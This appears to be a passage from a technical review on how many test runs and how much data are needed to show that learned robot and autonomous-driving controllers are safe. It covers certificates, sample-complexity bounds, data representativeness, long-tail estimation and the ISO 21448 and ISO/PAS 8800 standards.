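Designing and certifying with the same data requires two to three times as many runs as a failure-free test, but this is often worthwhile because a failure-free test requires a finished controller. With all of these methods, though, the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, and none of them removes the problem that RAND described for cars.

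The numbers also depend on the runs being independent and coming from the conditions of use. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, makes the same point about PAC-Bayes, whose guarantee depends on how the robot's data were generated. Paccagnan and colleagues count each sequence of 64 gusts as one run, so gusts within a sequence can depend on each other without violating the independence assumption.

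The number of runs needed grows with $1/\varepsilon$ whatever formula is used, because in a short test a safe controller and a much safer one will nearly always both finish without a failure. Telling them apart with fewer runs requires information from outside the recorded runs, such as the physics of the machine.

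## Using knowledge of the system's dynamics to need less data

Engineers usually know something about a machine's physics before the first test. The warehouse robot's speed a tenth of a second from now depends almost entirely on its present speed, its load and the motor command. The more engineers can assume about the form of that dependence, the less data they need. A strong assumption can reduce the requirement to a handful of samples, while a weak one, such as that the machine responds smoothly, can require more samples than anyone could collect. If the assumption is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too, so an assessor has to check the assumption as well as the conclusion.

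### Linear systems

A system is linear if its next state is a weighted sum of its present state and its input:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t.$$

The state $x$ has $n$ numbers and the input $u$ has $m$. The engineers do not know the matrices $A$ and $B$.

For the robot's speed alone, this becomes $v_{t+1} = a v_t + b u_t$. Suppose the robot is standing still, and a motor command of 1 brings it to 0.2 metres per second in one step. The command then returns to 0, and one step later the robot has slowed to 0.18. The first step gives $b = 0.2$ and the second gives $a = 0.9$, so two measurements determine how the robot responds to every command at every speed. But if the robot cruises at 2 metres per second on a constant command of 1, every step gives the same equation, $2 = 2a + b$, so even a whole day of such driving would not determine $a$ and $b$.

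Willems and colleagues proved in 2005 how varied the input has to be. Their result, known as Willems' lemma, applies to linear systems whose inputs can steer them to any state. Take every run of $n+1$ consecutive inputs in the recording and write each as a column of a matrix. If the rows of this matrix are linearly independent, the recorded states and inputs contain enough information to reproduce every possible motion of the system. The matrix has $m(n+1)$ rows, and a recording of $T$ samples gives $T-n$ columns. Independent rows require at least as many columns as rows, so

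$$T \ge (m+1)n+m.$$

A cart that balances a pole has four states (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole) and one input. Its dynamics are nearly linear when the pole is close to upright, and nine samples are enough, which is less than a second of data at ten samples per second.

De Persis and Tesi used the lemma to design a stabilising controller without first calculating $A$ and $B$. They put the recorded states, inputs and next states into three matrices, $X_0$, $U_0$ and $X_1$. For any linear controller $u = Kx$, some matrix $G$ satisfies $X_0G = I$ and $U_0G = K$, and the controlled system then behaves as $x_{t+1} = X_1G\,x_t$. Finding a $G$ that makes this system stable is a convex problem that standard software can solve. The result holds with certainty, whereas a failure-free test always leaves some probability of error. But it covers only a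 linear controller on an exactly linear machine with no noise, and it cannot certify an already trained vision network.

Noise makes the nine samples insufficient. If a bump changes the robot's second speed reading by 0.01 metres per second, the estimate of $a$ changes by 0.05, because the robot was moving at only 0.2 metres per second. At 2 metres per second, the same bump would change the estimate by 0.005. With noise, many pairs of $A$ and $B$ fit the data, and the controller has to work for all of them. Larger movements and longer recordings rule out more of these pairs. If the noise is random, making the estimate ten times as precise takes about 100 times as many comparable samples.

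Most research on such recordings assumes that the noise never exceeds a known limit. Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, objects that real disturbances may exceed it and that designing for the worst case is often too cautious. His method averages repeated runs and needs only upper bounds on the mean and covariance of the noise. In one of his case studies, worst-case analysis finds no safe controller, but his method finds one and gives a probability of safety. The method works for polynomial systems as well as linear ones if engineers can list every term that might appear in the equations, so that the data only has to determine the coefficients.

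Even a much vaguer fact about the physics can save many tests. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) includes monotonicity among the structural properties that support guarantees. For example, if the robot's stopping distance never gets shorter as speed or load increases, then, apart from noise, the distance measured at full speed with a full load is an upper limit for every slower and lighter case. The engineers have to be sure of the direction of each effect, because a heavy load might improve the tyres' grip by pressing them onto the floor.

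### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

For nonlinear machines, engineers often look for a certificate function, which turns a claim about the whole future into conditions on single steps. A Lyapunov function $V$ shows that a machine settles at a target state, here $x=0$. If the machine moves according to $\dot x = f(x)$, the conditions are

$$V(0)=0, \qquad V(x)>0 \text{ for } x\neq 0, \qquad \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<0 \text{ for } x\neq 0.$$

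The last condition means that $V$ falls along every motion. Energy plays a similar role for a pendulum with friction, which loses energy as it swings until it hangs still.

A barrier certificate shows that a machine starting in a permitted set $X_I$ stays out of an unsafe set $X_U$. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, use these conditions for a horizon of $T$ steps:

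$$V(x)\le 0 \text{ on } X_I, \qquad V(x)>0 \text{ on } X_U,$$

$$V(x_{k+1})-V(x_k) < \frac1T\left(\inf_{X_U}V-\sup_{X_I}V\right).$$

The bracketed term is the gap between the lowest value of $V$ in the unsafe set and its highest value among the starting states. If $V$ rises by at most $1/T$ of this gap at each step, the machine cannot cross the gap in $T$ steps.

Suppose the robot makes an emergency stop towards a standing person. Its state is its speed $v$ and its distance $d$ from the person. It starts at no more than 2 metres per second and at least 2 metres away, and its brakes should slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is then $v^2/4$, and a suitable certificate is

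$$V = \frac{v^2}{4}+0.5-d.$$

$V$ is at most $-0.5$ at the start and at least 0.5 at contact, so the gap is 1. With the expected brakes, $V$ stays constant during the stop. If worn brakes slow the robot at only 1.5 m/s², $V$ rises by less than 0.05 per 0.1-second step. Over a horizon of 15 steps, the certificate allows a rise of up to 0.067 per step, so the robot still stops in time.

Engineers who know how the brakes behave can check these conditions by algebra for all speeds and distances at once, without any test runs. But as Samari and colleagues point out, the machine may be safe even if no function of the chosen form satisfies the conditions, so failing to find a certificate does not prove that it is unsafe.

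### Learning a certificate from recorded runs

When the equations for a system's dynamics are unknown, a neural network can serve as the certificate. The conditions on the starting and unsafe sets do not involve the dynamics, so engineers can check them on artificially generated states. Only the condition on how the certificate's value changes from one time step to the next needs data recorded from the machine.

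*Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, by Boffi, Tu and colleagues, trains a neural network as a Lyapunov function, whose value must fall along every recorded run. It proves that the probability that a new run violates this condition shrinks roughly as $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs and $k$ is the effective number of parameters in the function. The paper tests this on a simulated four-legged robot that receives a random push and returns to standing under a hand-tuned controller. With 50,000 training runs, the learned function failed for at most 1.11% of new pushes, with 99% confidence. This bound is the median over 30 repetitions, each checked on 10,000 extra runs. The bound was 1.99% when a tenth of the 50,000 runs were set aside for checking instead.

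These percentages describe how often the certificate fails, and the robot may well stay upright when it does. If the robot had recovered in all 50,000 runs, a direct test would show that its rate of falling is at most 0.009% at the same confidence, over 100 times lower.

Rickard and colleagues made such a comparison. Their algorithm trains the certificate mainly on the runs that violate the conditions most and counts how many runs influenced the result. As in Pick-to-Learn, a small count gives a tight bound. They also calculated the bound they would get from the same 1,000 runs by only checking whether each run was safe. The confidence level is 99.999%.

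| Simulated system | Limit on failures from the learned certificate | Limit from checking the runs directly |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, always safe | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Eight states, always safe | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Two states, some runs unsafe | 38.7% | 3.8% |

For the first system, learning the certificate also took about two hours, while the direct check took six seconds. A learned certificate therefore does not reduce the data needed to show that failures are rare, but it can be useful in other ways. Boffi and colleagues used a Lyapunov function learned from 1,000 runs of a pendulum to keep the pendulum steady against disturbances that were not in the data. Rickard and colleagues hope to use their certificates to design controllers.

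### Known dynamics with unknown disturbances

Often the equations are known and only the disturbances are not. The engineers may have a good model of how the robot brakes, for example, but no distribution for the grip of the floor. For this case Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, calculated how many disturbance samples a barrier certificate needs. They reverse the sign, so that their function $h$ is positive in the safe region and must keep at least a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of its value at each step:

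$$h(f(x,d)) \ge \gamma\,h(x).$$

Because the function $f$ is known, a computer can check each sampled disturbance $d$ against every state at once. If $h$ is a weighted sum of fixed terms, the simple formula of the scenario approach, with the weights as design variables, gives a number of samples sufficient to keep the violation probability per step to at most $\varepsilon$. A polynomial of degree four in two variables has 15 terms, so about 4,400 samples suffice for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 99.9% confidence. A bound based on the VC dimension, which also covers functions that are not weighted sums, gives about 66,000 for the same polynomial and guarantees only one step from one given state. The scenario bound applies to all starting states with $h > 0$ and extends to $k$ steps with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. In one example with two state variables, Wu and colleagues obtained a 95.1%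 probability of staying safe for five steps, from starting states that made up about 65% of the safe region.

For a controller that acts ten times a second, five steps last half a second, while the warehouse robot's six-minute mission has 3,600 steps. Keeping the failure probability of a whole mission below one in 100,000 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.8 in a billion. At 95% confidence, the formula then gives 13 billion disturbance samples, compared with only 1.1 billion steps in the failure-free test of 300,000 missions. The certificate does cover every permitted starting state instead of an average one, and measuring a floor's grip takes much less effort than running missions. The calculation also assumes that the disturbances in successive steps are independent, but a patch of oil usually affects more than one step.

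Requiring $h$ to satisfy its conditions under every sampled disturbance can be too strict. For a model of a jet engine, Wu and colleagues found no usable certificate of this kind even when they allowed a violation probability of 99%. They did find one when they required only that a barrier function not rise by more than a small amount on average, but it guaranteed at most 95.2% safety for a single step. The number of samples this version needs grows with $1/\tau^2$, where $\tau$ is the permitted error in the average, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

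If the dynamics are also unknown, the guarantee is much weaker. A typical guarantee in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers only the next step, which is safe with a probability of at least 99% for 99% of states. The remaining 1% could include all the dangerous states. Because the data must now cover both states and disturbances, the permitted share of violations among all samples is $0.01\times0.01$, and the formula requires roughly 100 times as many samples as before.

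### Smooth systems and the growth with dimension

Engineers who know only that a machine responds smoothly can use a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function changes. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|g(x)-g(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\|$$

for all $x$ and $y$. Suppose the robot is safe wherever $g \le 0$, and $L = 10$. If a test finds $g = -0.05$ at one point, then $g$ cannot be above zero anywhere within 0.005 of that point. Tests at a spacing of 0.01 along a line can therefore cover the whole line, including the points that nobody tested.

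With $d$ state variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, a grid with spacing $h$ has about $(1/h)^d$ points. At a spacing of 0.01, that is 10,000 points for two variables and $10^{12}$ for six. A simulator that checks 1,000 points per second would finish the first grid in ten seconds and the second in 32 years.

*Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2024) uses random points instead of a grid, but the number needed still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. One of its examples is a simulated BMW with three state variables, two for position and one for heading, that must stay in its lane at 5 metres per second. The paper uses 18 billion simulated steps (3,000 random disturbances for each of 6 million states) to show with 90% confidence that the car stays in its lane for 0.3 seconds with a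 probability of at least 80%. This guarantee holds from every starting point, whereas eleven failure-free runs from random starting points would support the same two percentages only on average over starting points.

Even that guarantee depends on the Lipschitz constant. Salamati and colleagues estimated it at 10 by measuring the steepest slopes between pairs of samples and extrapolating to the maximum. With their numbers, the proof fails if the true constant is above about 10.3. If it were 20, they would need about eight times as many states. An estimate from samples can easily be too low, because the steepest part of the function may lie between them. In the warehouse, a narrow wet strip could double the robot's stopping distance over a few centimetres. If all the test points are on dry floor, the robot passes every test, the estimated constant is small, and the calculation wrongly classifies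 the wet strip as safe. More computing with the same constant cannot correct this. A limit derived from the physics, such as the lowest possible friction, is much better evidence than one fitted to the same data.

Wu and colleagues also say that one step in this kind of proof needs additional justification. Salamati and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the error from averaging over a finite number of disturbances. The inequality applies to a function fixed in advance, but the optimisation chooses the barrier function after seeing the data. Picking the best of 100 controllers by their test records creates a similar difficulty.

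Rickard and colleagues compared their method with a Lipschitz approach on an electric motor with two state variables. The Lipschitz approach needed 257,149 samples to show with 99% confidence that the motor is always safe. Their method needed only 1,000 runs, but it showed the weaker claim that at most 1% of runs are unsafe. With four state variables, even $10^{19}$ samples gave the Lipschitz approach practically no confidence. The number of runs required by the guarantees of Boffi and colleagues also grows quickly with the number of state variables when the guarantees have to cover a region instead of a share of runs. If the Lyapunov condition may fail only within a tenth of the region's radius around the target, the number of runs is proportional to $10^4$ for two state variables and $10^{12}$ for six.

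If only the system's smoothness is known, no algorithm can avoid this growth. Sharf (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Data-Driven Inference of the L2-gain*, proved this for estimating a single number, the largest factor by which a system can amplify a signal. If every sample gives zero output, the system may be zero everywhere, or its output may rise between the samples as steeply as the Lipschitz constant allows. To rule out the second possibility, the samples must lie so close together that small balls around them cover the whole set of inputs. Sharf also showed that about the same number of samples is enough to approximate the entire system. For a linear system, by contrast, a single recording can be enough.

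The main way to reduce the growth is to divide the machine into parts. Samari and colleagues treat these compositional methods as one of the field's three main branches. Suppose a robot's six state variables separate into three pairs, for its drive, its steering and its lift. Three two-variable grids have 30,000 points in total, instead of $10^{12}$. If each part also responds to one signal from the others, each grid gains a dimension and the total rises to 3 million, which is still easy to simulate. The separate results apply to the whole robot only if the parts influence one another weakly enough, which the engineers also have to prove. The separation would fail if, for example, raising the lift made the robot tip over when it turned.

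### Gathering data without causing the failure

All these methods need data from the machine, and some of the most informative states are close to the dangerous ones. Safe exploration starts with behaviour known to be safe and extends it in small steps. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function at every point, with an error band that widens with distance from past measurements.

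SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses this model to tune a controller's settings. Suppose the robot currently starts braking 3 metres from a test dummy, and the engineers want to shorten that distance while keeping at least half a metre of clearance. After a few stops from 3 metres, the model might predict a clearance of 1.5 ± 0.6 metres for braking at 2.5 metres. The lower end of that range is 0.9 metres, which is enough clearance, so the robot may try it. For braking at 1.8 metres, the prediction might be 0.8 ± 1.1 metres. The lower end is below half a metre, so SafeOpt does not allow it. Stops from 2.5 metres might then narrow the uncertainty at 1.8 metres to ± 0.25 metres. If the predicted clearance is still 0.8 metres, the lower end rises to 0.55 metres and the robot may brake at 1.8 metres.

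Tuning of this kind returns the machine to its starting position between trials, which a drone in flight often cannot do. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, remove this need. Their method learns the machine's dynamics during a single continuous run, in four repeated steps:

1. A Gaussian process fitted to all data so far defines the set of dynamics that are still plausible.
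2. The machine looks for a plan that keeps within the limits and ends in a known safe set under every one of these dynamics. Under at least one of them, the plan must also pass through a state where the model is very uncertain.
3. The machine begins to carry out the plan. If it reaches the uncertain state, it gains a useful measurement there. If it ends up somewhere else, the deviation itself shows that some of the plausible dynamics were wrong.
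4. The new data shrinks the set, and the machine plans again.

A drone that follows this method first keeps well away from obstacles, then flies closer as its predictions improve. Prajapat and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the machine stays safe throughout and learns the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time, though noise limits how fine that accuracy can be. They demonstrated the method on car racing and on drone flight with aerodynamic effects. The method cannot find every safe manoeuvre, because some may be reachable only through behaviour that has not yet been shown to be safe.

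The proof assumes bounded noise, exact knowledge of the current state and an initial safe set. It also needs a known limit $B$ on how irregular the dynamics can be. For each component $i$ of the dynamics, the error band at a combination $z$ of state and input is

$$|f_i(z)-\mu_i(z)| \le \sqrt{\beta_i}\,\sigma_i(z),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the estimate, $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation, and $\sqrt{\beta_i}$ a factor that increases with $B$. If the engineers set $B$ too low, the band is too narrow and the machine may try something dangerous while the calculation still rates it as safe. The assumption thus carries the same risk as a Lipschitz constant guessed from data, with the difference that a real machine acts on the error at once.

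A long exploration without an accident also cannot replace a failure-free test, because the controller changes as it learns and the method is designed to avoid situations it cannot yet handle. An assessor can use the resulting model to design the final controller or check a certificate, but measuring that controller's failure rate requires new runs in ordinary use.

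## Checking that the data represents the conditions of use

The formulas for test length assume independent runs drawn from ordinary use. Recordings from cars and robots rarely meet that assumption, so the number of miles or images in a data set usually overstates the evidence it contains. Neighbouring frames repeat each other, rare situations are absent, and logs describe failures wrongly or too briefly. An assessor can check for each of these faults.

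### Repeated data

Suppose engineers measure how often the warehouse robot's vision network overlooks a person, using $n = 100$ drives with $m = 100$ frames each. If a dark jacket hides a worker in one frame, it will probably hide the same worker in the next. Let $v$ be the variance of the result for a single frame and $\rho$ the correlation between two frames from the same drive. The variance of the number of failures in one drive is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho v$:

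$$mv + m(m-1)\rho v = mv\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

If the drives are independent of one another, the failure rate estimated from all $nm$ frames has a variance of $v[1+(m-1)\rho]/(nm)$. With $N$ independent frames it would be $v/N$. Setting the two equal and solving for $N$ gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For $\rho = 0.5$ the denominator is 50.5, so the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. With no failures, 200 independent frames support an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, compared with 0.03% for 10,000. More frames from the same drives would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed $n/\rho$, which is 200 here. Spreading the 10,000 frames over 1,000 drives would raise the effective number to about 1,800.

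The formula is common in other fields. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for repeated answers from an AI model, and *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies it to repeated trials of the same programming task. The second paper defines $\rho$ as the share of the variance that is between tasks rather than between repeats of the same task. Engineers can estimate $\rho$ for a robot by comparing the variance in results between drives with the variance within a drive.

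A test without failures has no such differences, so the engineers must take $\rho$ from another measurement, such as the error in the network's distance estimates. The formula is exact only for the precision of an average, so it is a rough guide for a failure-free test. The safest choice is to count each drive as one observation, which leaves 100 observations and a limit of 3%.

Near-copies of training frames in the test data do more harm, and splitting the frames at random would put neighbouring frames in both sets. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, prevented this by keeping their training and test drives in separate geographical regions. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, cut driving sessions of up to 50 minutes into ten-second clips of 20 frames and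 counted each clip as one sample, but two clips from the same session can still be very similar.

### Situations that are missing from the data

Driving includes many kinds of events that are each very rare, which engineers call the long tail. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a data set from the robotaxi company Waymo. An automatic search for rare and challenging scenarios kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the driving, and human review reduced this to 0.03%. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots because they matter more than any other outcome but are too rare to turn up in the training data.

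A long tail matters more when it contains more kinds of surprise. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 surprises the warehouse robot. If there are ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10,000 encounters, a log of 20,000 encounters will include most of them, and the engineers can fix them one by one. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million encounters, the same log will include about 20, all different. Fixing those 20 lowers the rate of surprises by only 0.02%. Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a simple process of driving, failing and fixing could be inadequate for a tail like this.

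The Good–Turing estimate helps to tell the two cases apart. It concerns what *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the missing mass, the probability that the next observation is of a kind that the data does not contain. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in $n$ observations, the estimate is

$$\hat M_0 = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). It works because an encounter would have been new to someone who had seen only the others in the log exactly when its kind occurs once. The share of such encounters is $f_1/n$.

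With ten kinds of surprise, about three would appear exactly once in the log, and the estimate would be 0.014%. With 100,000 kinds, each of the 20 surprises would be the only one of its kind in the log, and the estimate would be 0.1%, the full rate of surprises.

If 40 kinds of situation each appear only once in the 20,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is about one in 500. A fleet of 50 robots with one encounter per mission would have about 16 such encounters on its first day. To stay below one contact in 100,000 missions, the robot can fail in at most one in 200 unfamiliar situations, even if it never fails in a familiar one. Engineers can partly test how the robot handles unfamiliar situations by keeping certain kinds out of the training data and using them only in the test.

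The estimate requires independent observations. If the engineers count frames instead of encounters, each strange situation appears in dozens of frames, so hardly any kind of situation appears just once, and the estimate falls almost to zero.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, study when engineers can stop collecting data. They assume that one type of traffic scenario is still undiscovered, choose its probability, and simulate how many samples give a 95% chance of seeing every type, including that one. For a catalogue of 15 motorway scenarios, they need about 3,000 samples if the undiscovered type has a probability of one in 1,000, and 330,000 if it has a probability of one in 100,000. These numbers are close to the $3/p$ of the failure-free test, with "no new type" in place of "no failure". But the simulation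 covers only one undiscovered type. When many rare types may be missing, Good–Turing is the better check because it estimates their total probability.

### Combinations of conditions

Both calculations need a list of kinds, and someone has to decide how finely to divide them. If condition $i$ has $k_i$ possible values, $d$ conditions have $k_1 k_2 \cdots k_d$ combinations. Ten conditions with five values each give almost ten million combinations.

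In *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026), the share of data in rarely seen categories rose as the categories became finer. The data were 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn on the body. Sorting them by activity gave 14 categories, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. In the finest division tested, about 95% of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five recordings. This figure depends on the choice of categories as much as on the data, because adding enough detail would make every recording unique. An assessor should therefore ask for categories based on differences that might affect whether the machine fails.

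Even a large and well-balanced data set can contain very few examples of uncommon conditions occurring together. Naumann and colleagues matched their data set to the proportions of real driving, with 4% on rural roads, 9% at night and 5% on snow or ice. If these conditions occur independently, all three coincide in 0.018% of the driving, or about 90 minutes of the 8,192 training hours and two minutes of the test data.

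A common compromise is to cover every pair of values. The ten conditions above have 1,125 pairs of values, and each test scene contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include them all. These scenes may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a wet floor and a reflective vest.

Covering every condition also does not make the proportions right. A goodness-of-fit test compares the observed number $O_i$ in each category with the number $E_i$ expected in use:

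$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

Suppose a tenth of all encounters happen at the dim end of the hall, but only 70 of 1,000 independent recordings come from there, rather than the expected 100. Then $\chi^2 = 30^2/100 + 30^2/900 = 10$. With two categories, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the recordings very probably under-represent the dim end. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), EASA anticipates tests of this kind for aviation data.

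Engineers can correct the proportions by measuring the failure rate $r_i$ in each category and weighting it by that category's share of use $w_i$, which gives an overall rate of $\sum w_i r_i$. Weighting does not make up for missing data, however. Seventy encounters without a failure at the dim end of the range support an upper limit of only about 4% on the failure rate there.

### Coarse logs and wrong labels

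A log recorded in the right conditions can still omit what went wrong. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by missing a danger. They use conservative Bayesian inference for an assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor fails in at most one of about nine billion decisions, and who wants 95% confidence in a chosen limit afterwards.

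The level of detail in the log affects the assessor's confidence only once there has been a failure. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor's confidence returns to 95% after roughly ten billion more correct decisions. If it also records the type of failure, this takes about ten trillion. At ten decisions per second, one car would need about 30 years in the first case and 30,000 in the second.

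As with a first death in road testing, the assessor has to allow for the possibility that good systems almost never fail, in which case a failure suggests that the system is not a good one. If the log shows that the monitor missed a danger, the same problem arises if good monitors might almost never miss one, even if they sometimes raise false alarms. Without evidence that even good monitors make each type of error at some minimum rate, no number of correct decisions can restore the assessor's confidence. The figure of ten trillion assumes that this evidence exists.

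A less detailed log can therefore make approval look easier, which gives developers an incentive to record less detail. When a log lacks detail, Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every way of dividing the recorded failures into types and using the lowest result. Two failures can be divided in three ways.

Their model assumes that every label is correct, but correct labels are hard to obtain for a monitor. If the car brakes and there is no collision, nobody has observed what would have happened without braking, so analysts have to reconstruct it from the recorded data.

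False reports of failure are easier to correct than overlooked failures. If reviewers wrongly report a contact in one mission out of 10,000, and the robot's true rate is one in 100,000, ten of every eleven reported contacts are false, but there are few enough to recheck easily. Overlooked contacts could be in any of the missions marked clean. If reviewers catch only a share $s$ of contacts, the failure-free test needs $3/(ps)$ missions instead of $3/p$. With $s = 0.8$, the robot's 300,000 missions become 375,000.

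A second team can estimate $s$ by reviewing a sample of missions without seeing the first team's results. If it finds 20 contacts and the first team reported 16 of them, $s$ is about 0.8. The true value is probably lower, because both teams are likely to overlook the same faint contacts.

### What more training data achieves

Developers often plot a controller's performance against the amount of training data. Naumann and colleagues did this for a network that plans a car's path from camera images, using 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. They measured the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions three seconds ahead. The error kept falling as they added data, but more and more slowly. They estimated that another 1% improvement would take 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000. By their fitted curve, even unlimited data would improve this network by less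 than 7%. A larger network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's performance at 8,192.

In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), a household robot's success rate rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, and was 82% with 160. The paper attributes the remaining failures to states that the robot reaches only through its own actions, and which are therefore missing from expert demonstrations. People have to supply this data by correcting the robot when it reaches those states.

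Demonstrations in new surroundings usually help more than further demonstrations in the same ones, as expected from the effective sample size. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) trained a policy to stack cups in simulation. Adding demonstrations in a fixed set of simulated worlds soon brought little improvement. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 1,000, success in 100 unseen scenes kept rising as the number of training worlds grew from 10 to 1,000. *RoboPocket* (2026) cites an earlier study of real robots, which also found that the variety of environments and objects mattered far more than the number of demonstrations per scene.

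Careful selection can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Dimlioglu and colleagues estimated how quickly a driving network improves with clips from each of four cities, then repeatedly added the clip with the largest expected gain. Clips from Boston and Singapore helped most at first, and those from Pittsburgh helped most later. The method needed less than a fifth as many clips as random selection to reach the same score for compliance with driving rules. A popular alternative, picking the clips the network was least certain about, did worse than random selection. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) selected robot demonstrations by their estimated influence on performance and reported success rates on real robots up to 30% higher than with earlier selection methods.

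None of these curves guarantees safety, first because they may measure the wrong thing. When Naumann and colleagues let their networks drive in a simulator, the average distance before the car left the drivable area levelled off at about one kilometre after 256 hours of training data, although the prediction error continued to fall. The scenarios were two simple motorway drives with little traffic. In Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), however, which used about 500,000 hours of driving, simulated driving performance did improve with scale. A developer therefore cannot infer driving performance from prediction error alone.

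Extrapolating a curve is also risky. Naumann and colleagues used their data up to 2,048 hours to predict that the network would reach a certain accuracy with 4,793 hours, but it needed 8,192. Safety targets lie much further beyond the measured range. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that the failure rate in three robot tasks falls as a power of the number of demonstrations, and that more precise tasks need far more of them. If quadrupling the data halves the failure rate, reducing it from one in 10 to one in 100,000 takes 100 million times as many demonstrations. Nobody knows whether the same curve would hold that far. Its points are average success rates on common tasks, which contain almost no information about failures that occur once in 100,000 attempts.

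### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 require

Two international documents for road vehicles address these questions, but neither requires a specific number of miles, images or scenarios. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when no part is broken but the system's abilities or specification fall short. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) gives the example of a car that does not recognise sheets of ice on a truck ahead and is therefore following too closely when they fall.

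Putze, of the German Aerospace Center, notes that the standard has few binding requirements compared with other standards. Developers must set qualitative or quantitative acceptance criteria for hazardous events. They then choose a validation target, which is the hours or representative miles of testing needed to show that they meet the criteria (*Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets*, 2022). One chapter of the standard covers the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios (ISO, 2022). The Good–Turing estimate would be suitable evidence about this risk, but quantitative methods appear only in a non-binding annex, according to Fraunhofer's conference preview, *Safetronic 2024*.

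ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It applies to AI in safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. Its chapter on data describes a life cycle in which developers analyse how faults in a data set could affect safety, use the results to set requirements, and then design and build the data set. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the properties that the requirements should address: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Completeness includes covering the defined input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data.

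These properties can be tested only once someone sets numerical targets for them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that, for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over, developers have not already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that they have done so.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how to translate a vehicle-level safety requirement into one for a network that detects stop signs. The vehicle's safety analysis first sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins uses that limit, along with the camera's frame rate, the car's braking distance and the way the car combines frames, to derive a requirement that the network detect a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres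 of it. Under the failure-free formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes 59 independent frames without a miss, which in practice means one frame from each of 59 signs.

Whether this makes the car safe depends on how the misses are distributed across signs. At 16 metres per second and ten frames per second, the car records 50 frames of each sign within 80 metres. If misses were independent, it would practically never overlook a sign in all 50. But a network also meets the 95% requirement if it detects 19 of every 20 signs in every frame and completely misses the other one, perhaps because a branch partly covers it. To support the original claim about missed signs, the engineers have to count signs instead of frames. Showing that the car misses no more than one sign in 10,000 takes 30,000 signs without a miss.

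## Replacing road and field tests with simulation and accelerated tests

Data from 30,000 stop-sign encounters or 300,000 robot missions is much easier to collect in a simulator than in the real world, because nobody gets hurt and many computers can run tests at once. But measuring rare failures takes a lot of computation even in simulation, and a simulator can model them inaccurately.

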